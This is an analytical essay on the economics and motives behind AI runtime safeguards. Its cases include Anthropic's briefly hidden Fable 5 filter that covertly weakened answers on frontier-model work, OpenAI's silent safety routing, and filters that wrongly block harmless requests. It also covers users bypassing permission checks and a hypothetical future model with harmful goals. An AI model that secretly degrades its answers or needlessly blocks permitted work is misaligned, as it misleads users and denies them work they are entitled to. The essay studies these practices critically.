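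Charging by the amount of text suits a chatbot, where the filter reads each short message once, but it suits a coding agent less well. In the earlier example, the classifier read 4 million tokens because it reread the transcript before each of the 200 commands. Rereading is cheap on a model with a cache, but a filter with a single price for all text would charge for it in full every time. The developer could send only the latest command, but then the filter would have no record of what the user had asked for, which is what auto mode most often misjudges.

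A filter sold by another company also can't use a probe, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't give outsiders access to their models' internal activity. The seller has to run a second model on the text, so its customers pay for computing that Anthropic and OpenAI can largely avoid.

Large companies still have reasons to want their own filter, such as keeping staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot. In August 2026, Anthropic began letting enterprise customers connect one to Claude through an inference hook, which holds each prompt until the customer's security server allows or rejects it. The customer decides what happens if that server fails, and Anthropic keeps a record of every rejection. A company that uses the feature pays for its own filter on top of the ones Anthropic already runs.

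### What each way of paying encourages

A company that profits from each check has a reason to run too many. Anthropic's choices don't fit that incentive very well. It exempts file reads and most edits from review, uses a mid-priced model for the rest, and lets customers pick another. It has also been moving enterprise customers to server review, which removes the separate calls it could bill for.

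Customers respond to the charge too, and the realistic way for them to avoid it is to bypass all permission checks, as many users already do. They would be unlikely to go back to approving commands by hand, because that would cost more. If a programmer who costs the company $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each of the 200 prompts, the prompts take 33 minutes and cost about $33, compared with 90 cents for the classifier. Most users who bypass the checks probably wanted to avoid interruptions and never thought about the price, but a charge gives them one more reason not to turn the checks back on.

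Bypassing the checks would probably lose money for the company as a whole. If, to use invented figures, one session in 1,000 would otherwise end in a $5,000 accident and the classifier stops four out of five of these accidents, the checks save an average of $4 a session. At one accident in 10,000 sessions, they save only 40 cents, which is less than they cost. An individual programmer may see it differently, because the employer pays for both the checks and most accidents.

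When the seller absorbs the cost of the checks, customers have no financial reason to switch them off. This matters most for a default setting, which also applies to people who never thought about permissions. Anthropic doesn't charge for the check, but it can recover the cost because it sells the work that the check makes possible. Customers whose agents run for longer use up their limits sooner and may move to a more expensive plan.

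The seller then saves money on every check it skips or simplifies. Some savings are harmless, such as caching the transcript or letting a sandbox handle routine commands. Replacing the classifier with a weaker one would also save money, and the change would be hard for customers to notice. Server review makes it easier to hide, because the customer's choice of classifier applies only to the calls that Claude Code makes itself. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and a run of deleted databases would cost it far more than a weaker classifier would save.

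By contrast, the company includes the cost of filters against dangerous misuse in the price of the model. If prices followed computing costs exactly, an overhead of 1% would add about 4 cents to the $4 that Anthropic charges for a million input tokens on Opus 5.5. Everybody pays the same rate, even though a chemist's questions set off the expensive second check more often than a novelist's. Charging the chemist more would be fairer in a narrow sense, but it would also penalise people for working in a sensitive field.

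Providers probably have to include the cost of these filters in the price. Few customers would buy a filter on their own questions, and if the charge were optional, the people who most needed checking would be the first to opt out.

Once the price is fixed, the company keeps whatever it saves by making the filter cheaper. This gives it as much incentive to make the filter less thorough as to develop inventions such as the probe. Customers can't shop for a filter separately, because it comes with the model.

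But they can switch to another model, and that risk limits how much a company can gain from blocking requests. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Perla isn't neutral, because his company benefits when customers use several models. But the day the article came out, Anthropic cut the price of cached input on its top model by 75% and told users to expect far fewer interventions, which suggests that it was hearing similar complaints.

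This also makes it unlikely that Anthropic blocks requests to earn money from them. In the table, a biology block brings in between 2.5 cents and $1, and part of that covers Anthropic's costs, since the main model has to process the input before a probe can check it. Losing one large customer would cancel out the income from a great many blocks. But the charge does mean that customers now pay for processing requests that the biology filter wrongly blocks, a cost Anthropic covered before September.

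A company that sells only filters has no reason to protect the sales of a particular model. Its customers can test several filters on their own examples and switch between them without changing models, which should reward accuracy. But customers will mostly test for what could hurt them, such as leaked data or an offensive reply, so sellers will concentrate on the same things. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offer filters but also sell access to models, and a free or cheap filter may be worth more to them as a way to attract developers than as a product.

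## Safeguards that protect the seller's business or are tied to access

Anthropic now bills for blocks by certain filters. Two of these, which target building competing AI models and extracting Claude's reasoning, also protect the company from its rivals. The filter on building competing models caused a public dispute when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the company originally applied it without telling the customer.

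### The hidden filter on Fable 5

In its launch announcement on 9 June, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of Fable's filters passed a request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed another filter only in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information. If a request concerned developing frontier models (the most capable language models), Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answer without telling the user.

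Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which listed three ways of doing this. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could apply a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of values. In each case the user would receive what looked like an ordinary answer from Fable.

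Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The filter would have weakened about 30% of the answers those organisations received if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times as much, which is plausible for AI developers.

Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended one, according to the original text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That was apparently hard to achieve, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model.

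Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Some critics usually agree with Anthropic about safety, and one, Behnam Neyshabur, had helped lead its work on an AI scientist. Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its share sale just over a week before, so a commercial motive was easy to suspect.

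Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason. On 11 June it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and listed the changes at the front. US government export controls took Fable offline the next day, so customers had little chance to try the visible fallback before July.

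### Copying a model and building a rival

Press accounts disagreed about the hidden filter's purpose. WinBuzzer described it as a safeguard against distillation. But Fable had a separate distillation filter that was visible from the start, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day.

The two filters detect different things. Distilling Claude requires a great many of its answers, but the questions can be about any subject. The hidden filter was triggered by the subject of the request, and Anthropic's examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of specialised AI chips. An engineer who asked for help with a training system could trigger it without intending to train a model on Claude's answers.

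Anthropic's stated reason was that it might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The company had raised this concern four months earlier in its *Risk Report* (2026), so it did not invent the argument to answer its critics. But in that report it was much less sure that slowing others down would help. Anthropic wrote that faster progress leaves less time to study risky systems and pass laws, but may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian governments. The company concluded that it "isn't obvious" whether acceleration raises or lowers the overall risk.

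The system card contains another safety argument, which got less attention. If a future Claude model had harmful goals, it could do serious damage while working inside another AI company, where Anthropic can't monitor it well. Anthropic counts the filter among the things that make such use less likely. This argument doesn't depend on whether faster AI progress is good or bad, but it can justify only a modest restriction because Anthropic already rates the danger as very low.

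Anthropic has since added a similar filter to Opus 5.5, though not to the weaker Opus 5, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For Fable, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists writing kernels (the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic doesn't say which chips it means. It may have in mind Chinese developers, who have limited access to Nvidia's best hardware, but that is a guess.

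### Why Anthropic hid it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the statement in which Anthropic both reversed and defended its decision to make the safeguard invisible. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard must be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, it said, so the company could release one quickly "with very few false positives".

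The reasoning is sound up to a point. A user who sees a fallback notice knows that the request triggered the safeguard, and can reword it until the notice goes away. To guard against this, the company needs a wide safety margin, which catches more innocent requests. If the filter is hidden, an engineer who tries twenty wordings gets twenty plausible answers and has to work out which are good, perhaps by running an expensive experiment.

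However, Anthropic had announced the filter in a public document. A rival laboratory could read the document and compare Fable's answers with another model's, or avoid using Fable for its most important work. Customers whom the filter had flagged by mistake were the least likely to notice a weakened answer, since they had no reason to think the filter applied to them.

Hiding the filter also made each mistake more harmful to the customer and less costly to the company. As an invented example, suppose a visible filter wrongly flags 1,000 requests, and each wastes $2 of somebody's time. A hidden filter wrongly flags only 100, but each customer builds on a bad answer and loses $500 of work. The hidden filter does $50,000 of damage, 25 times as much as the visible one. In the earlier formula, *L* counts only the business that the company loses, and customers who don't know they got a worse answer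 are less likely to leave. They also can't report the mistake, so it would have been harder for Anthropic to find out how many false positives there were.

### What visible fallback fixed

The change addressed the complaint that paying customers couldn't tell what they had received. Users now see which model answered and can take the question elsewhere. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert had called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". He praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore the trust that Anthropic had broken. A fallback notice can't prove that there are no other hidden filters, although Anthropic did disclose this one itself.

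It also removed most of the danger to research. Ball had warned that silent interference could damage many kinds of work, including his own. A researcher who sees a fallback can discard the result or count it separately. In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's filters, scored 88%. Anthropic could explain much of the difference because it knew that Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20.9% of Fable's attempts. If the filter had been hidden, outside testers would have seen the lower score without knowing the reason. Even a visible filter, though, prevents anyone from measuring how well Fable does the work it refuses.

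Neyshabur complained that the filter would weaken Claude's help with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic says the filter targets a narrow set of tasks and should not affect most AI research. Now that the fallback is visible, medical researchers can test that claim on their own work.

The change did not remove Anthropic's interest in hindering rivals. An engineer at a competing company still doesn't get Fable's help. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might catch more harmless requests. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research while refusing to let others do so, and said this increases the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

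Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic is entitled to refuse to help its competitors even if its reason is partly commercial. That seems right, since businesses don't usually have to help rivals replace them, though Ball thought antitrust regulators might take an interest. The argument is weaker as a defence of calling the refusal a safety measure. Ball worried mainly that the policy would support the claim that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify a monopoly. People who come to believe that may also start to doubt the filters against bioweapons, where Anthropic has much less to gain commercially.

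### Why one filter can serve two purposes

Filters that protect a model's reasoning raise the same problem. Before answering a hard question, a model writes out intermediate steps, which the company normally hides or summarises. Lambert assumes these steps are unusually good material for training another model, because they show how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. A rival that obtained them in bulk could reproduce some of Claude's abilities for much less than Anthropic spent developing them.

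Such a copy might lack Claude's safeguards, so somebody could ask it for help with a weapon. It would also compete with Claude for customers, and the same filter works against both the safety risk and the commercial one. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the model's thoughts.

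On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic enforces its rule against extracting the model's reasoning more strictly than its other rules. If someone asks either model to repeat its reasoning word for word or write it to an outside file, Anthropic blocks the request with no fallback. Users may still ask "why did you do that?" or have Claude explain a code review. On Fable, the filter also covers attempts to extract the summary of the model's thinking.

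Lambert suspects that companies can't stop extraction completely without making their models less intelligent, because reasoning models have a strong tendency to reveal their reasoning. He has no inside evidence for this, but if he is right, a company has to choose how much usefulness to give up for protection. A company worried mainly about dangerous copies might give up more usefulness than one worried mainly about sales. Lambert says Anthropic would get more sympathy from researchers if it explained the problem openly.

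### Evidence that could separate the motives

Anthropic's public statements can't show whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage, because a company with either motive would cite safety. Its exceptions are better evidence. Anthropic says it worries about developers who lack adequate safeguards. If safety were the only reason, a developer with strong safeguards should be able to apply for an exemption, as security professionals and biologists can. Anthropic's help pages describe no such programme for people who build models, which is some evidence of a commercial motive. But checking a rival's safeguards would be difficult, and an exemption would not address the concern that AI is advancing too quickly everywhere.

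If Anthropic started selling rivals the right to train on Claude's reasoning without requiring safeguards on the resulting models, the safety argument for the filter would look very weak. The argument would look stronger if Anthropic kept the filter even though a large customer threatened to leave over it. Internal records could also help, particularly if they showed whether safety or sales staff had asked for the filter. Unlike a court or regulator, an ordinary customer could not demand those records.

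Another test is whether the company restrains itself in the same way. Howard objects that Anthropic didn't, at least in June. In November it decided to delay training its next model, which is some evidence that it takes the pace of AI development seriously when its own products are at stake, although a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with giving up the work.

Comparing the filters on different models does little to show whether a filter is there for safety or for business reasons. Opus 5.5 has a filter on frontier development and Opus 5 does not. Concern about dangerous capabilities would explain this difference, but a commercial motive would explain it equally well, because Opus 5.5, the more capable model, is also worth more to a rival.

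Anthropic's strategy makes the two motives hard to separate even in principle. It argues in the risk report that staying among the leading AI companies lets it develop safety methods that others can adopt, and gives it more credibility with governments. On that view, keeping a rival from catching up is good for safety. Someone at Anthropic could sincerely believe this and still be wrong, since staff have little incentive to question a belief that benefits the company. Anthropic most likely has both motives for these filters, and it would probably have adopted the distillation filter for either one alone. This is less clear for the filter on frontier development, because Anthropic doubts whether slowing other developers makes the world safer.

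### Paying to use Grok's image tools

Some companies restrict a risky feature to certain customers, most simply by charging for it. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January, Grok began telling people who asked for images on X that only paying subscribers could create or edit them.

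The British government rejected the paywall as a solution. The prime minister's spokesperson called it insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence, and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The Verge reported that the paywall didn't work as described, since free users could still edit images by other routes, including Grok's separate website and app. On 12 January the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act.

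Two days later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It kept the paywall, arguing that payment helps hold people who break the law accountable. Payment does help somewhat, because subscribers usually leave payment details that the police can trace, and even a small fee discourages casual abuse. But payment doesn't show why somebody wants an image. It also gives the company income from people who keep misusing the tool, which weakens its financial interest in stopping them.

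Blocking the images themselves was a much better safeguard, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the user has paid. X introduced the block only after the government objected and Ofcom began investigating. This timing suggests that outside pressure gave the company more reason to prevent the harm, although X might already have been working on the block.

### Proving a legitimate need

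Vetted access works differently, because customers have to show who they are or what they need the model for. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same at launch, but Fable was open to anybody who paid, while Mythos also required approval. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is available only through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend important software. Since Anthropic charged no extra for removing the filters, it had no direct financial reason to make them so annoying that customers would pay to avoid them.

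Exemptions can also be limited to what a user's work requires. When it launched Fable, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filter still in place. A vaccine researcher, for example, has no obvious need for help with hacking. Anthropic now gives organisations approved under its life-sciences programme access to its most capable models for their internal research. Its cyber programme offers Opus 5 with fewer restrictions to organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through that programme.

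OpenAI has similar arrangements. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team. Security researchers who need more permissive models can apply for a further, invitation-only programme. At the time, when a request to GPT-5.3-Codex looked like risky security work, OpenAI rerouted it to the older GPT-5.2, and users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity. For biology, OpenAI announced a special access programme in 2025 that offered less restricted models to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

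Proof of identity is weaker than proof of need. A passport shows that a person exists and makes them easier to find afterwards, which may deter misuse, but a criminal can have one. Proof of need takes more work to check, and it favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. Anthropic's life-sciences programme verifies organisations, so a well-known laboratory will find it easier to get through than a researcher between jobs or a small group in a country that Anthropic's staff know little about.

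These programmes also let a company sell to hospitals and security firms that would otherwise go elsewhere, and an approved customer may hesitate to switch if that means being vetted again. The company therefore has an incentive to be lenient when vetting large customers. One way to check for this would be to compare how often it rejects large and small customers with equally good reasons for applying.

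### Trust signals

Anthropic doesn't list the "account trust signals" that its filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 use. The signals might include a verified employer, the account's age or its record of blocked requests.

Such signals can make a filter much more accurate without any improvement in its classifier. Suppose a filter catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 in every million requests from new accounts are dangerous, the filter flags 90 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct. If only one in every million requests from well-established accounts is dangerous, the filter still flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Blocking every flagged request from established accounts would inconvenience many honest people to stop one dangerous request, so it makes sense to treat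 the two groups differently.

Attackers will respond by stealing or buying trusted accounts, so even trusted accounts need some checks for the worst harms. New users are wrongly blocked more often until they build up a record, and they may never learn why.

Payment could also indirectly become a trust signal. A long record of paid invoices is some evidence that an account is genuine, but it also marks a customer the company would hate to lose. The company therefore has a reason to relax the filter for big spenders whether or not they are safer. Outsiders could test for this by sending the same harmless but borderline questions from accounts that differ only in how much they spend. If big spenders were blocked less often, the company would need to show that they were less likely to misuse the model.

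## What users suspect, and what the evidence shows

Most users never learn what signals a filter used or what a check cost. They judge a safeguard by what they can see, such as a refusal, a slower answer, a different model or a larger bill. Their suspicions fall into four main kinds, each leading to a different prediction.

Some users suspect that a safeguard is really a way to cut costs. If so, the replacement model should be cheaper to run, and the company should be most eager to switch users who pay a flat fee. Others suspect that a safeguard exists to sell more tokens, which makes sense only where customers pay by the token or can buy extra usage. Still others suspect that it protects the company from rivals or lawsuits. It should then appear soon after a legal threat, or block work that helps competitors, as Anthropic's hidden filter on Fable 5 did. Finally, some users think the safeguard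 is just inaccurate. If so, its mistakes benefit nobody, and the company would fix them if it could.

More than one of these can be true of the same safeguard. A company afraid of being sued will accept many false positives, so a filter built to avoid lawsuits is likely to be inaccurate as well.

ChatGPT is the most useful case for telling the suspicions apart, because OpenAI changed its routing three times between August and December 2025, and some of the changes probably raised its costs while others lowered them. OpenAI is unlikely to have made any of them to sell more tokens, because ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed fee, though extra usage might push some of them onto a more expensive plan.

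### GPT-5's router and the cheaper models

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older models that many users had been choosing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 was several models, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive, and a router picked one for each message. Many people took it to be a single model, as Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

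Almost at once, some users complained that the router now sent all their questions to cheaper and less capable models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, found this easy to believe and wrote that platforms will push people to the cheapest option whenever they can. Companies do have that incentive on a flat-fee plan, but the same argument would apply to any company's router, so it can't establish what this one did.

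OpenAI's response is consistent with either a router designed to save money or one that malfunctioned. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying users and raised subscribers' limit on reasoning to 3,000 messages a week. It also said it had fixed bugs in the routing and would show which model was answering. A router that sent hard questions to a weak model by mistake would have produced the same complaints as one designed to save money. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that making it work well is "very nontrivial". He also believed, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes split one question between models, which would explain answers that contradicted themselves.

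The best evidence on cost is a set of figures from Altman, reported by The Decoder, an AI news site. According to these figures, the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they usually cost more to run. At least in this respect, the router was sending people to more expensive models than they had been choosing for themselves.

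The router could still have saved OpenAI money overall if the new everyday model was cheap enough. Suppose an ordinary answer from the old default model cost 1 unit, a reasoning answer costs 10, and Altman's percentages are shares of messages. (The costs are invented, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.) Before the router, 100 messages from free users included one reasoning answer and cost about 109 units. With seven reasoning answers, they cost 163 units if the new everyday model costs the same as the old one. If the new model costs less than about 42% as much, the total drops below 109 and OpenAI saves money.

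The same calculation gives a different result for Plus subscribers. The cost of their reasoning answers rises from 70 units per 100 messages to 240, which is more than the 163 units that all 100 messages cost before, so the total would rise even if everyday answers cost nothing. On these numbers, the router might have cut the cost of serving free users but would have raised the cost of serving subscribers, unless GPT-5's reasoning was also much cheaper than that of the models it replaced.

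The average may not reflect what happened to the users who complained, though. A subscriber who used to pick a reasoning model for every question may well have received answers that cost less to produce after the change, while the typical subscriber received more expensive ones. Those heavy users were also the most likely to notice. They could therefore be right that their own answers got cheaper, even though the router didn't make answers cheaper overall.

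### Sensitive messages to GPT-4o

The September dispute concerned a runtime safeguard more directly. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI had begun testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch from the user's chosen model to "a reasoning model or GPT-5". Turley said that the system judged each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

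Many subscribers were furious. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off. The lack of notice must have added to their anger, because OpenAI had promised only the month before to show people which model was answering.

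Cost cutting is a poor explanation for this change. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-4o, the answer probably cost OpenAI more. When GPT-5 without reasoning replaced it, the effect on cost is unknown, because OpenAI has not said what either model costs to run. The detector that flags sensitive messages also uses some computing, and it has to process messages that it never reroutes. A company trying to save money would more likely move everyone to a cheaper model than reroute only emotional conversations.

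Two details prevent us from ruling out the theory completely. First, The Decoder reported that users had found signs of a second replacement model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to answer requests for something potentially illegal. "Mini" suggests a small model, which would probably be cheap to run, though a name is weak evidence. Second, people attached to GPT-4o may have had unusually long conversations with it. Long conversations are expensive to process, so any saving per token would add up to more.

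The suspicion that OpenAI was protecting itself from lawsuits fits the evidence much better. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI first announced on 2 September that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whatever model the user had selected. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* had sued the month before. As with the parental controls, the timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. A legal motive also wouldn't make the safeguard a sham, because the lawsuits OpenAI feared were over harm to vulnerable users, and reducing that harm would reduce the lawsuits too.

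The complaint about accuracy has the most direct evidence. A user known as Lex found in tests that the system often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's persona. The Decoder reports that one other user documented the switch and that others confirmed similar results. These tests were informal, and OpenAI was still adjusting the system, so they can't establish an error rate. However, anyone with an account could have repeated them.

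A subscriber on OpenAI's community forum gives a similar account in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. ChatGPT had declined to comment on the subscriber's appearance in a photograph and had refused a question about office politics at an imaginary company. Support staff attributed the switching to the safety test. The subscriber suspected a bug, because Turley had described the switches as temporary but the conversation stayed on the restricted model whatever came next. The post asks for an opt-out and for more openness about which model is answering, but it doesn't accuse OpenAI of switching models to save money.

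As with filters on dangerous requests, most of the messages that a fairly good detector flags will be harmless if what it looks for is rare. In an invented example, 10 of every 10,000 messages show acute distress, and the detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the rest. About 100 of the 109 switches it triggers are then mistakes, without any hidden motive. The nine people it correctly flagged are also unlikely to post a review.

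### Removing the router

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan. They then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model manually. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, gave two commercial reasons. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router had also raised OpenAI's costs by sending more questions to expensive models. OpenAI itself said these users preferred the standard chat experience.

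The explanations are compatible. If people leave because answers are slow, that shows they prefer speed, and the company loses both the users and the money it spent on reasoning for them. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. A single unnamed source is weak evidence for the fall in daily use, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting a cheaper service as something its users had asked for.

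With the removal, OpenAI also stopped routing distressed users to models meant to handle such conversations, at least on those two plans. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests than its predecessors. In its published results, Instant roughly matched or beat the reasoning models on most of the tests, including those on mental health and emotional reliance. If those results hold up in real conversations, free users lost little protection. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model that passes test questions may still miss distress that emerges gradually over a long conversation.

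The router stayed on for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, so whether a person kept this extra protection depended on what they paid rather than on how much they might need it.

The table compares these changes with OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which came after about two weeks' notice.

| Change | Probable effect on OpenAI's running costs | Does cost cutting explain it? |
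|---|---|---|
| General router, August 2025 | Higher for Plus subscribers, unclear for free users | Possibly, for free users |
| Safety routing, September 2025 | Higher when a reasoning model answers, unknown when GPT-5 does | Poorly |
| Router removed for free and $5 users, December 2025 | Lower | Well, along with the fall in daily use |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | Probably lower, since OpenAI had one less model to keep running | Fairly well |

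Some users did connect the retirement of models with money. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, quotes one participant who thought a company's talk of protecting users from themselves was cover for a redesign aimed at "cost containment". This is the clearest statement of the cost-cutting suspicion in any of the research, but it comes from one person and concerns the retirement of a model, not a filter or a monitor. Another participant, like many others in the study, accepted intervention over suicide or child abuse but objected to guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". That complaint is about how far a safeguard reaches, and someone could make it while fully trusting the company's intentions.

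OpenAI could settle much of the argument about cost by publishing a few figures that outsiders don't have: what each model costs per answer, how many messages the safety system switched to another model, how many of those went to a reasoning model, and how much longer the new answers were. Without these figures, outsiders can say little more than that the September change probably raised OpenAI's costs. Users who claim to know whether the switch saved money are guessing.

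### What forum complaints can show

A forum thread shows that at least one person holds a suspicion, but not how common it is, because people with a grievance are much more likely to post. Upvotes are only slightly better evidence. Platformer mentions a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch. The post also described how GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression, so it is unclear whether voters agreed with the accusation or sympathised with the writer's loss.

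Threads are better evidence of the kinds of complaints people make, as long as the reader doesn't assume a motive the writer never mentioned. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, for example, the Codex customer asks five questions without accusing OpenAI of running reviews to make money. The question about billing might reflect that suspicion, but anybody would ask it after finding an unfamiliar item in their usage report.

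The other user's reply is more worrying than the question. They guessed that large, tangled code files might be making the reviews take more work. If the reviews used too many tokens, they advised, the customer could go back to approving actions by hand or loosen the rules on what the agent may do. But the reviews were probably free under OpenAI's billing rules. A mistaken belief about cost might therefore have led a company to weaken a safeguard, even though nobody suspected OpenAI of bad faith.

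In August 2026, Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default set off a much larger argument on a popular discussion site for programmers. At least seven of the well over a hundred comments attributed a commercial motive to the company.

| What the commenters suspected | Comments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic makes manual approval tiresome, or leaves it that way, so that people will depend on auto mode | 4 |
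| Anthropic wants customers to use more tokens | 2 |
| Anthropic will recover the cost of the free checks by quietly tightening usage limits | 1 |

These counts involve some judgment. One of the two comments about tokens only told an old business story about a toothpaste company that sold more by widening the hole in the tube. One of the four about manual approval came from someone who joked about being a conspiracy theorist and later said they suspected the company of trying to lock customers in, not of wanting to do harm.

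Complaints about control and reliability came up more often. Several programmers approve commands by hand because they want to follow what the agent is doing and correct it early, which a classifier can't do for them. Some do it to save tokens, by stopping the agent before it starts a pointless task. Others said a classifier had blocked routine commands, or had let an agent use an administrator's account that its owner had forgotten to remove. One person found the check so slow at times that they mostly bypassed permissions. Many commenters also liked auto mode, and some had used it for months without trouble.

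The most common commercial suspicion in that discussion was that Anthropic wanted people to stop reviewing commands so that its agent could run for longer, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to sell checks. Anthropic does have an interest in long sessions, but there is no good evidence for the further claim that it made the prompts annoying on purpose. Other commenters attributed the annoyance to recent models writing long, complicated shell commands that saved permission rules fail to recognise. Anthropic may have had little reason to fix this quickly, but neglecting the problem would not mean it had created the problem deliberately.

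The suspicion about usage limits is at least testable. Anthropic had just stopped charging subscribers for the classifier, and it could offset that by shrinking their usage allowance. Customers could run the same set of tasks every month and record how much of the allowance it used. They would have to account for changes in the models, which may use more tokens on the same task for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

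### Studies of the protest over GPT-4o

Two studies examine posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o, which people used to protest the loss of GPT-4o. The studies are more systematic than a reading of forum threads, but all the posts come from people who were protesting or at least writing about the protest.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Lai then tested whether people who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights, such as consent or a say in how the service is run.

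Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that stated the loss explicitly, the ratio was 2.05. Lai found no clear link between loss of choice and the language of grief or betrayal.

The result depends on a small number of posts. Only 72 explicitly stated the loss of choice, and 22 of those used the language of rights. Sixteen of the 22 were among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Of the 41 posts with milder wording, 14.6% used the language of rights, no higher than in the rest of the sample. A computer also sorted the posts by searching for set phrases. Saying that a company forced a change is already close to the language of rights, so part of the link may come from the vocabulary and not from any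 effect of losing a choice.

The finding still matters for how companies introduce safeguards, because it suggests that people object to being overruled differently from how they object to losing something they liked. An automatic switch between models overrules the user whether it is meant to improve safety or save money. This may be part of why subscribers who had accepted a clumsy menu of models objected so strongly to a safety system that ignored their choice from it. Lai's study tested users' loss of choice, not their suspicions about motives, though one of the posts in its opening illustration calls OpenAI greedy.

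Wu's far larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the safety routing and the final retirement of GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand or objection, 20.85% opposed OpenAI's interventions in the model's behaviour. This category includes censorship, unnecessary warnings and a loss of warmth as well as routing and hidden substitution, so the share that objected to routing alone must be smaller. The largest category, at 46.26%, called on OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility in some other way.

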